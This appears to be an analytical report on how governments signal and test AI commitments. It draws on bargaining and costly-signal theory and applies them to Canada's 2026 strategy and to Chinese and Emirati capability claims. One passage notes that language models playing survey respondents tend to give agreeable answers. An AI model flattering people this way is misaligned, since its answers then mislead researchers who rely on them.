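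The tactic works only if the other side believes in the limit, and every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate it. Ideally, X's leader would convince Y that an agreement at 43 is certain to pass and that one at 44 is not. Carter did something similar before the Bonn summit by sending Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and discussing his own political problems at length with Schmidt, who came away believing that Carter could lift controls on oil prices by 1981 but not at once. However, governments often misjudge each other's internal politics. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that decision makers seldom tried to assess politics inside the other government and did badly when they tried.

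Later researchers named this idea the Schelling conjecture. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) adds voters who choose between candidates based on what they expect each one to do next. In its model, a tough reputation at home doesn't reliably help a leader abroad, because hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, accept worse deals than doves would.

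Leaders can also limit themselves by making public demands before talks begin. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) modeled this in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*. A public demand gives a leader bargaining power if settling for less would lose them support at home. But when both leaders would lose similar amounts of support this way, each has a reason to make a high demand whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had made one.

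The testing example shows how this happens. Without the campaign promise, agreements from 40 to 50 are possible. We assume each point on the scale is worth 1 to one leader or the other. X's leader gets 10 from an agreement at 40 and nothing from one at 50, and Y's leader gets the reverse. Either may publicly demand 6 of the 10 points, but a leader who then settles for less loses half a point of support for every point of shortfall. The table gives the results under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of predicting how two parties will divide a gain.

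| | Y makes no public demand | Y publicly demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **X makes no public demand** | X gets 5, Y gets 5 | X gets 4, Y gets 6 |
| **X publicly demands 6** | X gets 6, Y gets 4 | X gets 4.5, Y gets 4.5 |

Each leader does better by making the demand, whatever the other does. So both make it, settle at 45 as they would have anyway, and lose half a point each for disappointing their own public. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for secret negotiations. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, a follow-up to that article, such commitments on both sides can lead to war, even when each government knows exactly how strong and determined the other is.

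All of this depends on voters punishing a leader who settles for less, and the evidence for that is mixed. It also depends on what the leader has ruled out. At the AI summit in New Delhi, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI," Common Dreams reported. This resembles the "no new rules" promise and would make it awkward for the administration to join a global regulator. But it does not rule out agreements between two governments, and Washington has since agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing.

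### Speaking to two audiences at once

Constituents also hear what a leader tells foreigners in public, so Farrell and Gibbons's cheap-talk model applies here too. In that model, a speaker knows which of two things is true and addresses two listeners, who each act on what they believe.

Suppose a government is secretly planning either strict or light testing of AI models. It can talk to a foreign partner, to AI companies at home, or to both in public. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for a government with a strict plan and the second for one with a light plan. Each number is what the government gains if the listener believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the government would rather the listener believe a lie.

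| Case | Foreign partner | Companies | Both in public | Who can believe the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 1, 5 | The partner in private; both in public |
| Subversion | 2, 2 | −5, 3 | −3, 5 | The partner in private; nobody in public |
| Mutual discipline | 4, −2 | −1, 3 | 3, 1 | Nobody in private; both in public |

A listener can believe the government only if neither number in the pair is negative. Otherwise a government with one of the two plans would lie, and the listener would learn nothing from its words. In public both listeners hear the same statement, so the two listeners' numbers for each plan are added together.

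In the first row, the government benefits when its partner knows the truth, because the two can then coordinate. Hiding a strict plan from companies would keep them investing and gain the government 1, but lying in public would also mislead the partner and lose the government 2. The government is therefore honest with companies because its partner hears the same statement.

In the second row, companies would react to a strict plan by moving abroad, and the government would lose 5. It would now deny a strict plan in public, so no one can learn anything from its public statements, not even the partner, who could have believed the same words in private. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of summit meetings, where they write that making every statement public might result in "vacuous posturing."

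In the third row, the government always wants its partner to expect strict testing and companies to expect light testing, so neither can trust a private assurance. Both hear a public statement, so the government has to please one and disappoint the other. A government with a strict plan cares more about its partner's response (4 against 1), and one with a light plan cares more about investment (3 against 2), so each does best by announcing its real plan.

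Farrell and Gibbons list two further cases, in which listeners can believe the speaker both in private and in public, or in neither setting. They also prove that if each listener could believe the speaker in private, both can believe a public statement, because if honesty doesn't hurt the speaker with either listener alone, it doesn't hurt with both together. This result depends on there being only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three and found cases in which both private conversations are informative but no public statement is credible.

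A government may also prefer to be vague. Suppose that, in the third row, the partner assumes strict testing and companies assume light testing unless they hear otherwise. A government with a strict plan gets 4 from staying vague and 3 from announcing the plan. A government with a light plan gets 3 from staying vague and 1 from announcing it. This is a possible motive for the vague wording that Radu found in national AI strategies and considered deliberate.

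### How well the models fit AI agreements

Putnam's model applies most easily to treaties, but many AI pledges require no vote in any legislature. Presidents Biden and Xi needed no formal approval to affirm in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A pledge that needs no approval is easy to make, but few people at home have agreed to it.

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of president in Washington, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, an Asia Society briefing on the agencies that would have to carry out an AI deal. The briefing attributes this to the talks being run by general diplomats and White House staff, without agencies that had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. In two-level terms, the agencies that would have had to carry out a deal had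 never ratified anything.

Some pledges need no ratification because they require no action. Putnam noticed in 1988 that Western economic summits were emphasizing publicity more than substance. A leader could gain standing at home by appearing at a summit, without making an agreement that would be hard to get approved. Leaders can get the same benefit from an AI summit that ends in a general declaration.

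Companies often control what a government would be promising, such as access to AI models. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models before release, for up to 30 days according to Asia Society. Participation is voluntary, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) also reports. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise relies on voluntary arrangements with the leading developers. If Washington promised another country joint tests on this basis, any of these companies could keep the government from fulfilling the promise by withholding its model.

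*The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that companies will become more powerful and lobby against restraint, which would shrink the win-set further. But companies may not all want the same thing. A developer that already tests its models strictly would lose less from a joint standard than one that does not, and might welcome a rule that binds its competitors.

A government does not always need a company's consent. Asia Society reports that American officials used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Companies can refuse testing because the government chose a voluntary scheme. A new law could take away that choice, but the government would then depend on the legislature again.

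Voters and local communities also have some influence. ICAS's *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* lists American worries about jobs and inequality, along with local resistance to AI infrastructure, and argues that these reinforce a tendency to treat AI as a national security matter. On that account, home politics affects both which subjects American negotiators raise and which deals they can accept.

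In China, ministries and local governments do much of what legislatures do elsewhere. Asia Society lists the internet regulator, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the security services and the army among the bodies with a stake in AI. It finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* (2025) describes local governments as pivotal in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. Wu also finds that in both China and the United States, the technology industry increasingly acts as a regulator alongside the state and uses differences between local jurisdictions to advance its interests.

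Putnam thought diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship would find it harder to claim that domestic pressure prevented a concession. Chinese negotiators could make that claim about AI because so many ministries are involved, but foreigners would struggle to check it, since a ministry can block an agreement by doing nothing, without a public act like a Senate vote.

Both governments could also default on an agreement that nobody at home opposes. If they agreed to hold back any model above a certain level of danger, each would need an agency with the knowledge to measure the danger and the authority to stop the release. Asia Society finds that in both countries different bodies tend to hold the technical knowledge and the authority. Putnam counts whatever is needed to carry out an agreement as part of ratification, so defaulting for lack of such an agency would also be involuntary defection.

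Published work on AI agreements makes little use of two-level games. An analysis in China-US Focus treats AI governance between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, with each state as a single player. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, does not include domestic approval among the five processes it examines for putting an agreement into practice, which are building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives.

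The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the closest thing to a real test. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the convention's negotiation the first for a binding international AI treaty. The talks began in spring 2022 and took about two years. Council members, the European Union and non-European observer states, including the United States, took part.

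The main dispute over the Council of Europe's AI treaty was how it would apply to private companies. According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI governance*, Washington and its non-European allies wanted states to be able to choose other measures instead of applying the treaty's provisions directly to companies. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI consisted mainly of instructions to federal agencies, although it also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The article presents the American position as an extension of that focus. The European Union's own AI law covers both public bodies and companies, but the Union compromised because the United States might otherwise have left the talks. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the negotiation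 documents, finds that the level of protection fell during the talks.

This looks like Schelling's bargaining advantage, with the text moving toward the position of the side that could accept less. The same events also fit a simpler explanation, that American officials did not want binding rules for companies and would have opposed them even with a friendly Senate. To decide between the two, a researcher would need records of what those officials thought they could get approved.

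The concession may not have solved the ratification problem either. GPPi notes that the convention imposes legal obligations only on states that ratify it. While the text was still a draft, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* warned that the changes had done little to ease doubts about whether the United States could ratify it, given the Senate's record on major human rights treaties. The other governments had accepted a weaker text to keep the United States in the talks, without any assurance that it would be bound by the treaty.

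## How analysts test whether an announcement binds a government

A foreign government reading an AI announcement cannot see what the leaders who made it privately intend, and it may misjudge what they could get approved at home. It is more likely to work out what they gave up to make the announcement and what they would lose by abandoning it. Most of the tests analysts use are ways to estimate these losses.

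### Four kinds of cost

In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer consequences if it breaks its word, for example by giving voters a reason to punish it. It sinks costs when it spends money or other resources to send the signal, whatever happens later. Calling up troops does some of both, because the government spends the money at once and would look weak if it then sent the soldiers home.

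Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the government incurs them and in whether they depend on what it does later. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost.

| | Government pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Pays later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

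Installment costs are fixed payments that fall due in the future. If the United States builds a nuclear base in another country to show that it would defend that country, construction is a sunk cost, and guarding and running the base is an installment cost. Quek puts that installment cost at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe. A government pays a reducible cost up front and recovers some of it by keeping its word. A state that builds bomb shelters, for example, pays now but would lose fewer people in a war, so others have more reason to believe its threat to fight.

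Announcing a base does not spend any money, as Quek notes, and neither does announcing a data center or AI testing laboratory. Until construction starts, the cost is a future installment that a later cabinet may decline to pay, so the promise needs some other support, such as a contract with a cancellation fee.

In December 2017 Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory, and that the threat cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly." Each person read about only one kind of cost, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

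| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat more believable than a costless one. Installment costs also made it more believable, but that rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Respondents may have discounted payments that X had not yet made. A low cost of 2 helped only when X could recover it. The lack of effect for the other low costs fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. By the same reasoning, attaching a small budget to a sweeping AI promise may not make the promise more credible.

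Ratings are safer to compare within a row than between rows. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable whichever kind of cost is missing, but the average ratings for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have shifted the answers. Respondents were also judging a threat of war, not a promise to hold back.

### Costly signals in AI policy

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four costs to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test AI models, since critics can then hold it to its word. It can sink costs by building large testing facilities. It can take on installment costs by accounting for the chips in data centers year after year. One of CSET's examples of a reducible cost is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. These models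 are expensive to develop, but a developer might recover the expense later, presumably because the models are easier to correct and certify.

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, since a government that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its promise. The facility is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would not have built one, and a government that cared only about making its models stronger might want one too. CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs, but companies would bear much of that expense, so the requirements would mainly show that the government is willing to annoy them.

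Some costs of a statement are accidental. CSET gives the example of American statements about "democratic AI," which tie the technology to human rights and privacy. These statements may alienate partners who don't share those principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. So an analyst who finds that a statement was costly still has to ask whether the government foresaw the cost.

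Robert Jervis had drawn a different distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act that a government intends others to interpret through a shared understanding of its meaning, so a dishonest government can send one too. An index is evidence that observers believe is inherently linked to what a government can do or wants to do, which makes it hard to fake. For example, an official's assurance that a new data center is for civilian research is a signal, while the center's electricity use is an index of its size but not its purpose.

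Quek quotes Jervis's view that even Kennedy's blockade of Cuba "could have been a bluff." Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek treats the order as a reducible cost, because it would have made a war less damaging. The order probably also persuaded Khrushchev because his own agents had found it. But governments can manipulate indices. A government that knows rivals are watching its power consumption could run idle chips to look stronger.

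### Questions to ask of a text

Analysts can turn these ideas into questions about any AI announcement. Answers in the middle column suggest an international commitment, and answers in the right column suggest domestic signaling or cheap talk.

| Question | Suggests a commitment abroad | Suggests otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it, and with what authority? | A leader, foreign ministry or legislature able to bind the state | An adviser, or a ministry with no say in foreign policy |
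| In which language and outlet? | A diplomatic note, or a simultaneous official translation | A party newspaper or a speech to local supporters |
| Whom do its verbs instruct? | The government itself, toward a named state | Ministries, provinces, companies or citizens |
| Does it give money, deadlines and agencies? | Yes, for the promise to foreigners | Only for programs at home, or not at all |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Inspections, public data or visible acts | Secret systems or undefined terms |
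| What would reversal cost? | A foreign penalty or a forfeited deposit | A new press release |
| Did the other government publish the same words? | Yes | It published different words, or nothing |
| What else did the government do in those weeks? | It took costly steps that fit the promise | It only publicized the promise, or acted against it |

The questions analysts ask about an announcement measure different things, and the answers can conflict. A plan with funding and deadlines may promise nothing to other countries, and a government may publish an English translation for investors rather than diplomats. Analysts have to check claims about how advanced a country's models are in other ways, such as by looking at test results.

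When two governments describe the same agreement differently, as Washington and Beijing did in naming their AI talks, analysts can safely treat as mutual only the undertakings that appear in both versions. Asking what else a government is doing when it makes an announcement comes closest to looking for an index, meaning behavior that is hard to fake. If a government promises restraint on a weapon while ordering more of it, the order is better evidence of its intentions than the promise.

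### Ranking Chinese statements

Governments differ in how they show that they are serious. Carter (2021), in an article on deterrence between the United States and China, warns that these differences may lead to damaging misunderstandings. In China, much depends on the rank of the source. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, describe how to use that rank when reading Chinese warnings of military force. They sort statements into three parallel rankings.

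| Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Foreign ministry spokesman's statement | Observer article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a foreign ministry press briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

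*People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper, but only its editorials and commentator articles reliably represent the views of the party's Central Committee. Its ordinary signed articles do not, and Xinhua commentary does so only when the agency labels it as authorized.

The analyst then tracks the wording. China may first warn that an opponent is "playing with fire," and later that its own "forbearance has limits." A warning not to "complain later" is near the top of the scale. The analyst looks for escalation in both rank and wording.

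Godwin and Miller's main example is China's border conflict with Vietnam. In July 1978 regional officials protested about border incidents. A vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August, and by late October the foreign ministry was issuing "strong protests" in its own name. On November 10, just after Vietnam had signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, a *People's Daily* editorial told Hanoi not to "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings." Another editorial, on December 25, coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia and declared that Hanoi had "gone far enough." China attacked northern Vietnam on February 17, 1979.

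Godwin and Miller read the December editorial as a sign that Beijing had decided to use force, though this is easier to see in hindsight. They found similar warnings in 1991, during a debate in Taiwan over its claims to sovereignty, and no attack followed. They count that case as successful deterrence. They may be right, but then escalating warnings show how seriously Chinese leaders take a dispute, not whether they will fight.

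An announcement's rank matters more than its vocabulary, because the same threatening phrases often appear in low-level commentary, where they mean little. Rank can also mislead, since China's legislature may protest against a US congressional resolution simply because it is Congress's counterpart. The rankings also need updating, because newspapers introduce and drop formats and many more Chinese institutions now take part in foreign policy.

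For AI announcements, the useful part of this method is checking the source's rank and comparing the text with earlier ones on the same subject. A plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, outranks a single ministry's guidance, and both outrank a newspaper column. High rank shows that the leadership endorses a text, but not that the text is meant for a foreign audience.

### How far a statement should change a listener's mind

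These tests rarely give a yes or no. They change how likely it seems that a government is sincere, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the government is sincere before it makes the statement, and the posterior odds are the listener's odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the share of sincere governments that would make the statement divided by the share of insincere governments that would.

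In an example with invented figures, a listener starts with a 25 percent belief that a government is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 3. If 90 percent of sincere governments and 60 percent of insincere ones would make a general pledge, hearing it multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90/60). The odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. If the pledge instead lets foreign inspectors in, and only 60 percent of sincere governments and 10 percent of insincere ones would make it, hearing it multiplies the original odds by 6. The odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

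| Pledge | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the government makes it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pledge | 1.5 | 33% | 8% |
| Pledge with foreign inspectors | 6 | 67% | 13% |

When nearly every sincere government makes a pledge, refusing can be more revealing than pledging. In the last column, a general pledge raises belief by only 8 points, while a refusal lowers it by 17.

A listener can multiply the ratios for several statements only if each adds new information. A general pledge and a separate decision to admit inspectors might together give a ratio of 9 (1.5 × 6) and raise belief to 75 percent. But an insincere government would have a minister repeat the leader's pledge as readily as a sincere one would, so the ratio for the repetition is about 1 and belief should stay where it was.

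The percentages are the weak point because the record of AI pledges is too short to base them on. Writing down estimates still helps two analysts see whether they disagree about the government's past or about the new statement.

### Canada's 2026 strategy, line by line

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced Canada's new AI strategy, "AI for All," on June 4, 2026. The next day Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, promoted it in Montréal with a news release, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026). The release repeats the announcement in the way just described, so it should hardly change a listener's view of the plan.

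The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has the backing of the head of government, but it is neither a law nor an agreement with another state. Its language reveals little about its audience, because English and French are both official languages in Canada. The *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a plain-language summary by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, is more helpful because it describes the task as turning research strength into "real benefits for Canadians."

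Most of the listed actions begin with "Canada will," which sounds firm but doesn't identify who must act. One exception gives the Department of Finance until the 2026 budget to "work with experts to explore mechanisms" that encourage people to reinvest their gains in AI startups. The department could keep this promise by holding a few meetings, without adopting any mechanism.

| Promise | Money or date | How outsiders could check it | Who could object if Canada dropped it |
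|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Public accounts; published model evaluations | Researchers and opposition parties |
| Introduce online safety laws | None | See whether a bill appears | Voters, especially parents |
| Raise business use of AI from 12% to 60% | By 2034 | Official business surveys | Opposition parties |
| Create "up to 90,000" AI-related jobs and placements | By 2031 | Hard, since any smaller number also fits | Young job seekers |
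| Expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany | None | See whether other countries join | Germany and possible members |

Several of the numbers are loosely worded. In its list of outcomes, the government promises to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through AI adoption by 2031, but it later projects "over 250,000" AI-relevant jobs by the same year. The 12 percent starting point for business adoption counts firms that used AI to produce goods or services, while the 2034 target refers to firms that "will have adopted AI tools." If officials later count any use of a chatbot as adoption, the target will be much easier to reach.

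The $1.75 billion for venture capital comes from the 2025 budget, and the more than $2 billion for computing capacity consists of existing investments, so neither is new money. The additional $700 million to give smaller firms affordable computing power is 14 times the $50 million for the safety institute. The $50 million is the relevant figure for a foreign government that wants to know how much Canada will spend on testing dangerous models.

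The promise to expand the alliance is the closest of these to an international commitment. Canada and Germany launched the alliance in February 2026 to share AI models and infrastructure and to set common standards for evaluating AI. But the promise names no new member, sum or deadline, so Germany would struggle to show that Canada had broken it. Canada's obligations to Germany depend on what the two agreed in February, and an analyst should compare the German government's account of that agreement with the Canadian government's. A Canadian government with little interest in the alliance could have made the same promise, so the promise's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

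The government could easily reverse course. It describes "a commitment to dynamism" as part of the strategy and ends by promising to "review and update this plan." This is sensible when AI is changing quickly, but it also lets ministers revise any target without contradicting the document. The 2031 and 2034 targets fall after the next scheduled federal election, in 2029, so a different government may have to answer for them.

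Voters might not punish a failure much either. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) had a language model play 3,200 Canadian adults, with profiles drawn from a survey of real people's skills and circumstances. The model rated 20 of the strategy's policies on six-point scales. Its ratings of support fell in the upper half of the scale 99.5 percent of the time, but its ratings of whether a policy would improve adults' AI literacy did so only 35.9 percent of the time. These ratings don't measure public opinion, and language models tend to give agreeable answers. But if real voters also like the promises and expect little from them, the government would lose little support by dropping one.

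### When ordinary costs are too small

Some researchers think AI could eventually give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. It is very uncertain whether this is possible, but fear of it might lead a rival to start a preventive war. Patell and Guest doubt that a public vow of restraint would be enough to reassure such a rival, and they also considered Quek's other three kinds of cost.

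Any cost that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A government that sincerely intends to show restraint may also change its mind, or lose power to people with other aims, once domination becomes possible.

Sunk costs are an especially poor signal of restraint. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from using its advantage against a rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Unless the rival is convinced that the government is restrained, it will start a war in which the government loses 20. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Patell and Guest's model.) A restrained government would spend up to 20 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 100 later. An aggressive government would therefore spend any amount that a restrained one would, so the likelihood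 ratio is 1 and the rival learns nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 100. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival could rely on it without knowing which kind it faced. Ordinary audience costs are probably far too small for this.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. Diplomacy would help the United States learn whether rivals believe it. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, though training does not reliably make systems comply. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programs that use AI, and a say before any first strike. The wording would need care, because an earlier war powers bill covered combat operations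 by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, which might exclude a fast attack by AI-enabled weapons. New rules could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are nearly ready.

More speculative proposals try to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough, or to remove the option of attacking. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets under somebody else's control and lose them if it broke its promise. For example, it might keep AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This would be a reducible cost, but nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with a decisive advantage might take them back by force.

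"Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to be sure that the restriction was real, that nobody could trick the sensors and that the United States had no large arsenal of unrestricted weapons. Another mechanism would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar feature. After a complaint of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the United States might build new AI systems without the automatic switch, and Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

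## Claims about national AI capability

Outsiders can sometimes check a government's claim that its country's chips match Nvidia's, or that its models lead the world, as soon as it is made, whereas with a promise they have to wait to see what the government does. They can run the model, take the chip apart or count sales. But governments and companies largely decide what outsiders get to examine.

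### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Governments have reason to exaggerate their AI capability at home, because voters like to hear that their country is ahead and investors put money into apparent winners. Toward rivals, a government may prefer to look stronger or weaker than it is. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments that disagree about their relative strength do not compare what they know and avoid a war.

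In his example, two states are dividing something worth $100, and a war would cost each $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting (100 − 20) and will accept no less, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. If both think the odds are even, each expects only $30 from fighting (50 − 20), and both will accept any split that gives each at least $30. With these figures, an acceptable split exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140 percent or less.

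Secret weapons can push the total above that. Suppose each government has an AI weapon that the other doesn't know about, and each puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent. Each then wants at least $55. Both would gain from an honest exchange of information, but each wants a larger share, so each has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon shows that a rival therefore learns nothing from claims of strength that would be just as easy to make if they were false. A government may also hide its strength if revealing it would make its forces vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

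Some military capabilities work only while they are secret. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed this, the Americans needed years to recover part of the capability. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use this case to explain the choice governments face. A secret capability cannot deter anyone, rivals may not believe an unproven claim, and a demonstration may help them find a countermeasure.

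*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when others could duplicate it and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Green and Long's earlier essay describes one capability that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept the program secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercept technique was not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

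The same reasoning extends to AI, although Green and Long did not write about it. An AI system that has found flaws in a rival's networks resembles CANOPY WING, because the rival can repair the flaws once it learns about them. A high score on a mathematics test gives a rival nothing to repair, so a government loses little by publicizing it.

A refusal to allow outside tests is stronger evidence against a claim about a civilian model than against one about a secret weapon. Suppose an analyst thinks a new civilian model has a 50 percent chance of being as good as announced. If developers let outsiders test 80 percent of models that are as good as announced but only 20 percent of those that aren't (invented figures), a refusal should lower the analyst's estimate to 20 percent. A government would refuse tests of a secret weapon whether or not its claim was true, so its refusal should barely change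 the analyst's estimate.

### Models from Beijing and Abu Dhabi

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit sponsored by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government, unveiled Wu Dao 2.0 at a forum in Beijing. The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), called it the largest model of its kind in the world. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with 1.6 trillion for Google's Switch Transformer. The article was in English, so it publicized the record to foreign readers, but it also gave Chinese readers a reason for pride by crediting the academy's own software with overcoming "foreign technological bottlenecks."

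In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) later examined 26 Chinese models and found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models rather than a single one. The series included a language model, an image generator and a model for combining text and images. The largest version of the language model had 198 billion parameters. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, which made its abilities hard to assess.

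The parameter count would have been weak evidence even if BAAI had documented it fully. Some very large models use only a small part of their network for each input, so developers can train them with relatively little computation. In Ding and Xiao's figures, Alibaba's M6-10T has 10 trillion parameters and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 has 245 billion, but Yuan 1.0 took roughly 75 times as much computation to train.

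Foreign observers did much of the exaggerating. English-language coverage treated Wu Dao 2.0 as a symbol of "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China." In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding partly blames China's 2017 AI plan, which many Western readers took as proof that China already led. Ding estimated that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's GPT-3 on standard tests, which is a better measure of China's position.

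The claim for K2 Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, was easier to check because anyone could download the model. The state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released it with the technology group G42 in September 2025. They presented it as the equal of much larger models, a useful message for a country that wants investors and customers for its data centers. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that some of the test problems overlapped with the training data. The developers had also given K2 Think several attempts at each question and help from another model, while the models they compared it with got one attempt and no help. In the Zurich group's own tests, K2 Think did not match the larger models.

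K2 Think was still a capable model for its size. Its developers deserve credit for releasing it for download, since anyone who does that must expect others to test it. But more voters and investors may see the first headlines than the correction.

### Chinese AI chips

At a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, including an "independent and controllable" system of hardware and software, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. He was instructing officials and companies, not claiming that China had already caught up.

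Official statements about the chips themselves have sometimes been modest. In June 2025 *People's Daily* published an interview with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, who said that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones but that it could make up for this by linking many together. This message offered Chinese readers reassurance about American export controls and gave Washington less reason to tighten them.

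Companies with chips to sell have made bolder claims. *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports that Huawei, which was preparing to enter that market, stated that its Ascend 950PR ran AI models about 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. But Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 to comply with American export rules. *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese company, compared its Tiangai 300 with the stronger H200 and reported better results on selected metrics. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, so if the Tiangai 300 really is its equal, China's best chips in late 2026 were about three years behind by this measure. They were further behind if Iluvatar left out metrics on which its chip did worse.

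In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) independently tested an Ascend 950PR. They report that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target specification, so Huawei sells several versions of the chip and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. A buyer therefore needs to know which version a performance claim refers to. But Shan and Patel also consider Huawei's software mature, and expect the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

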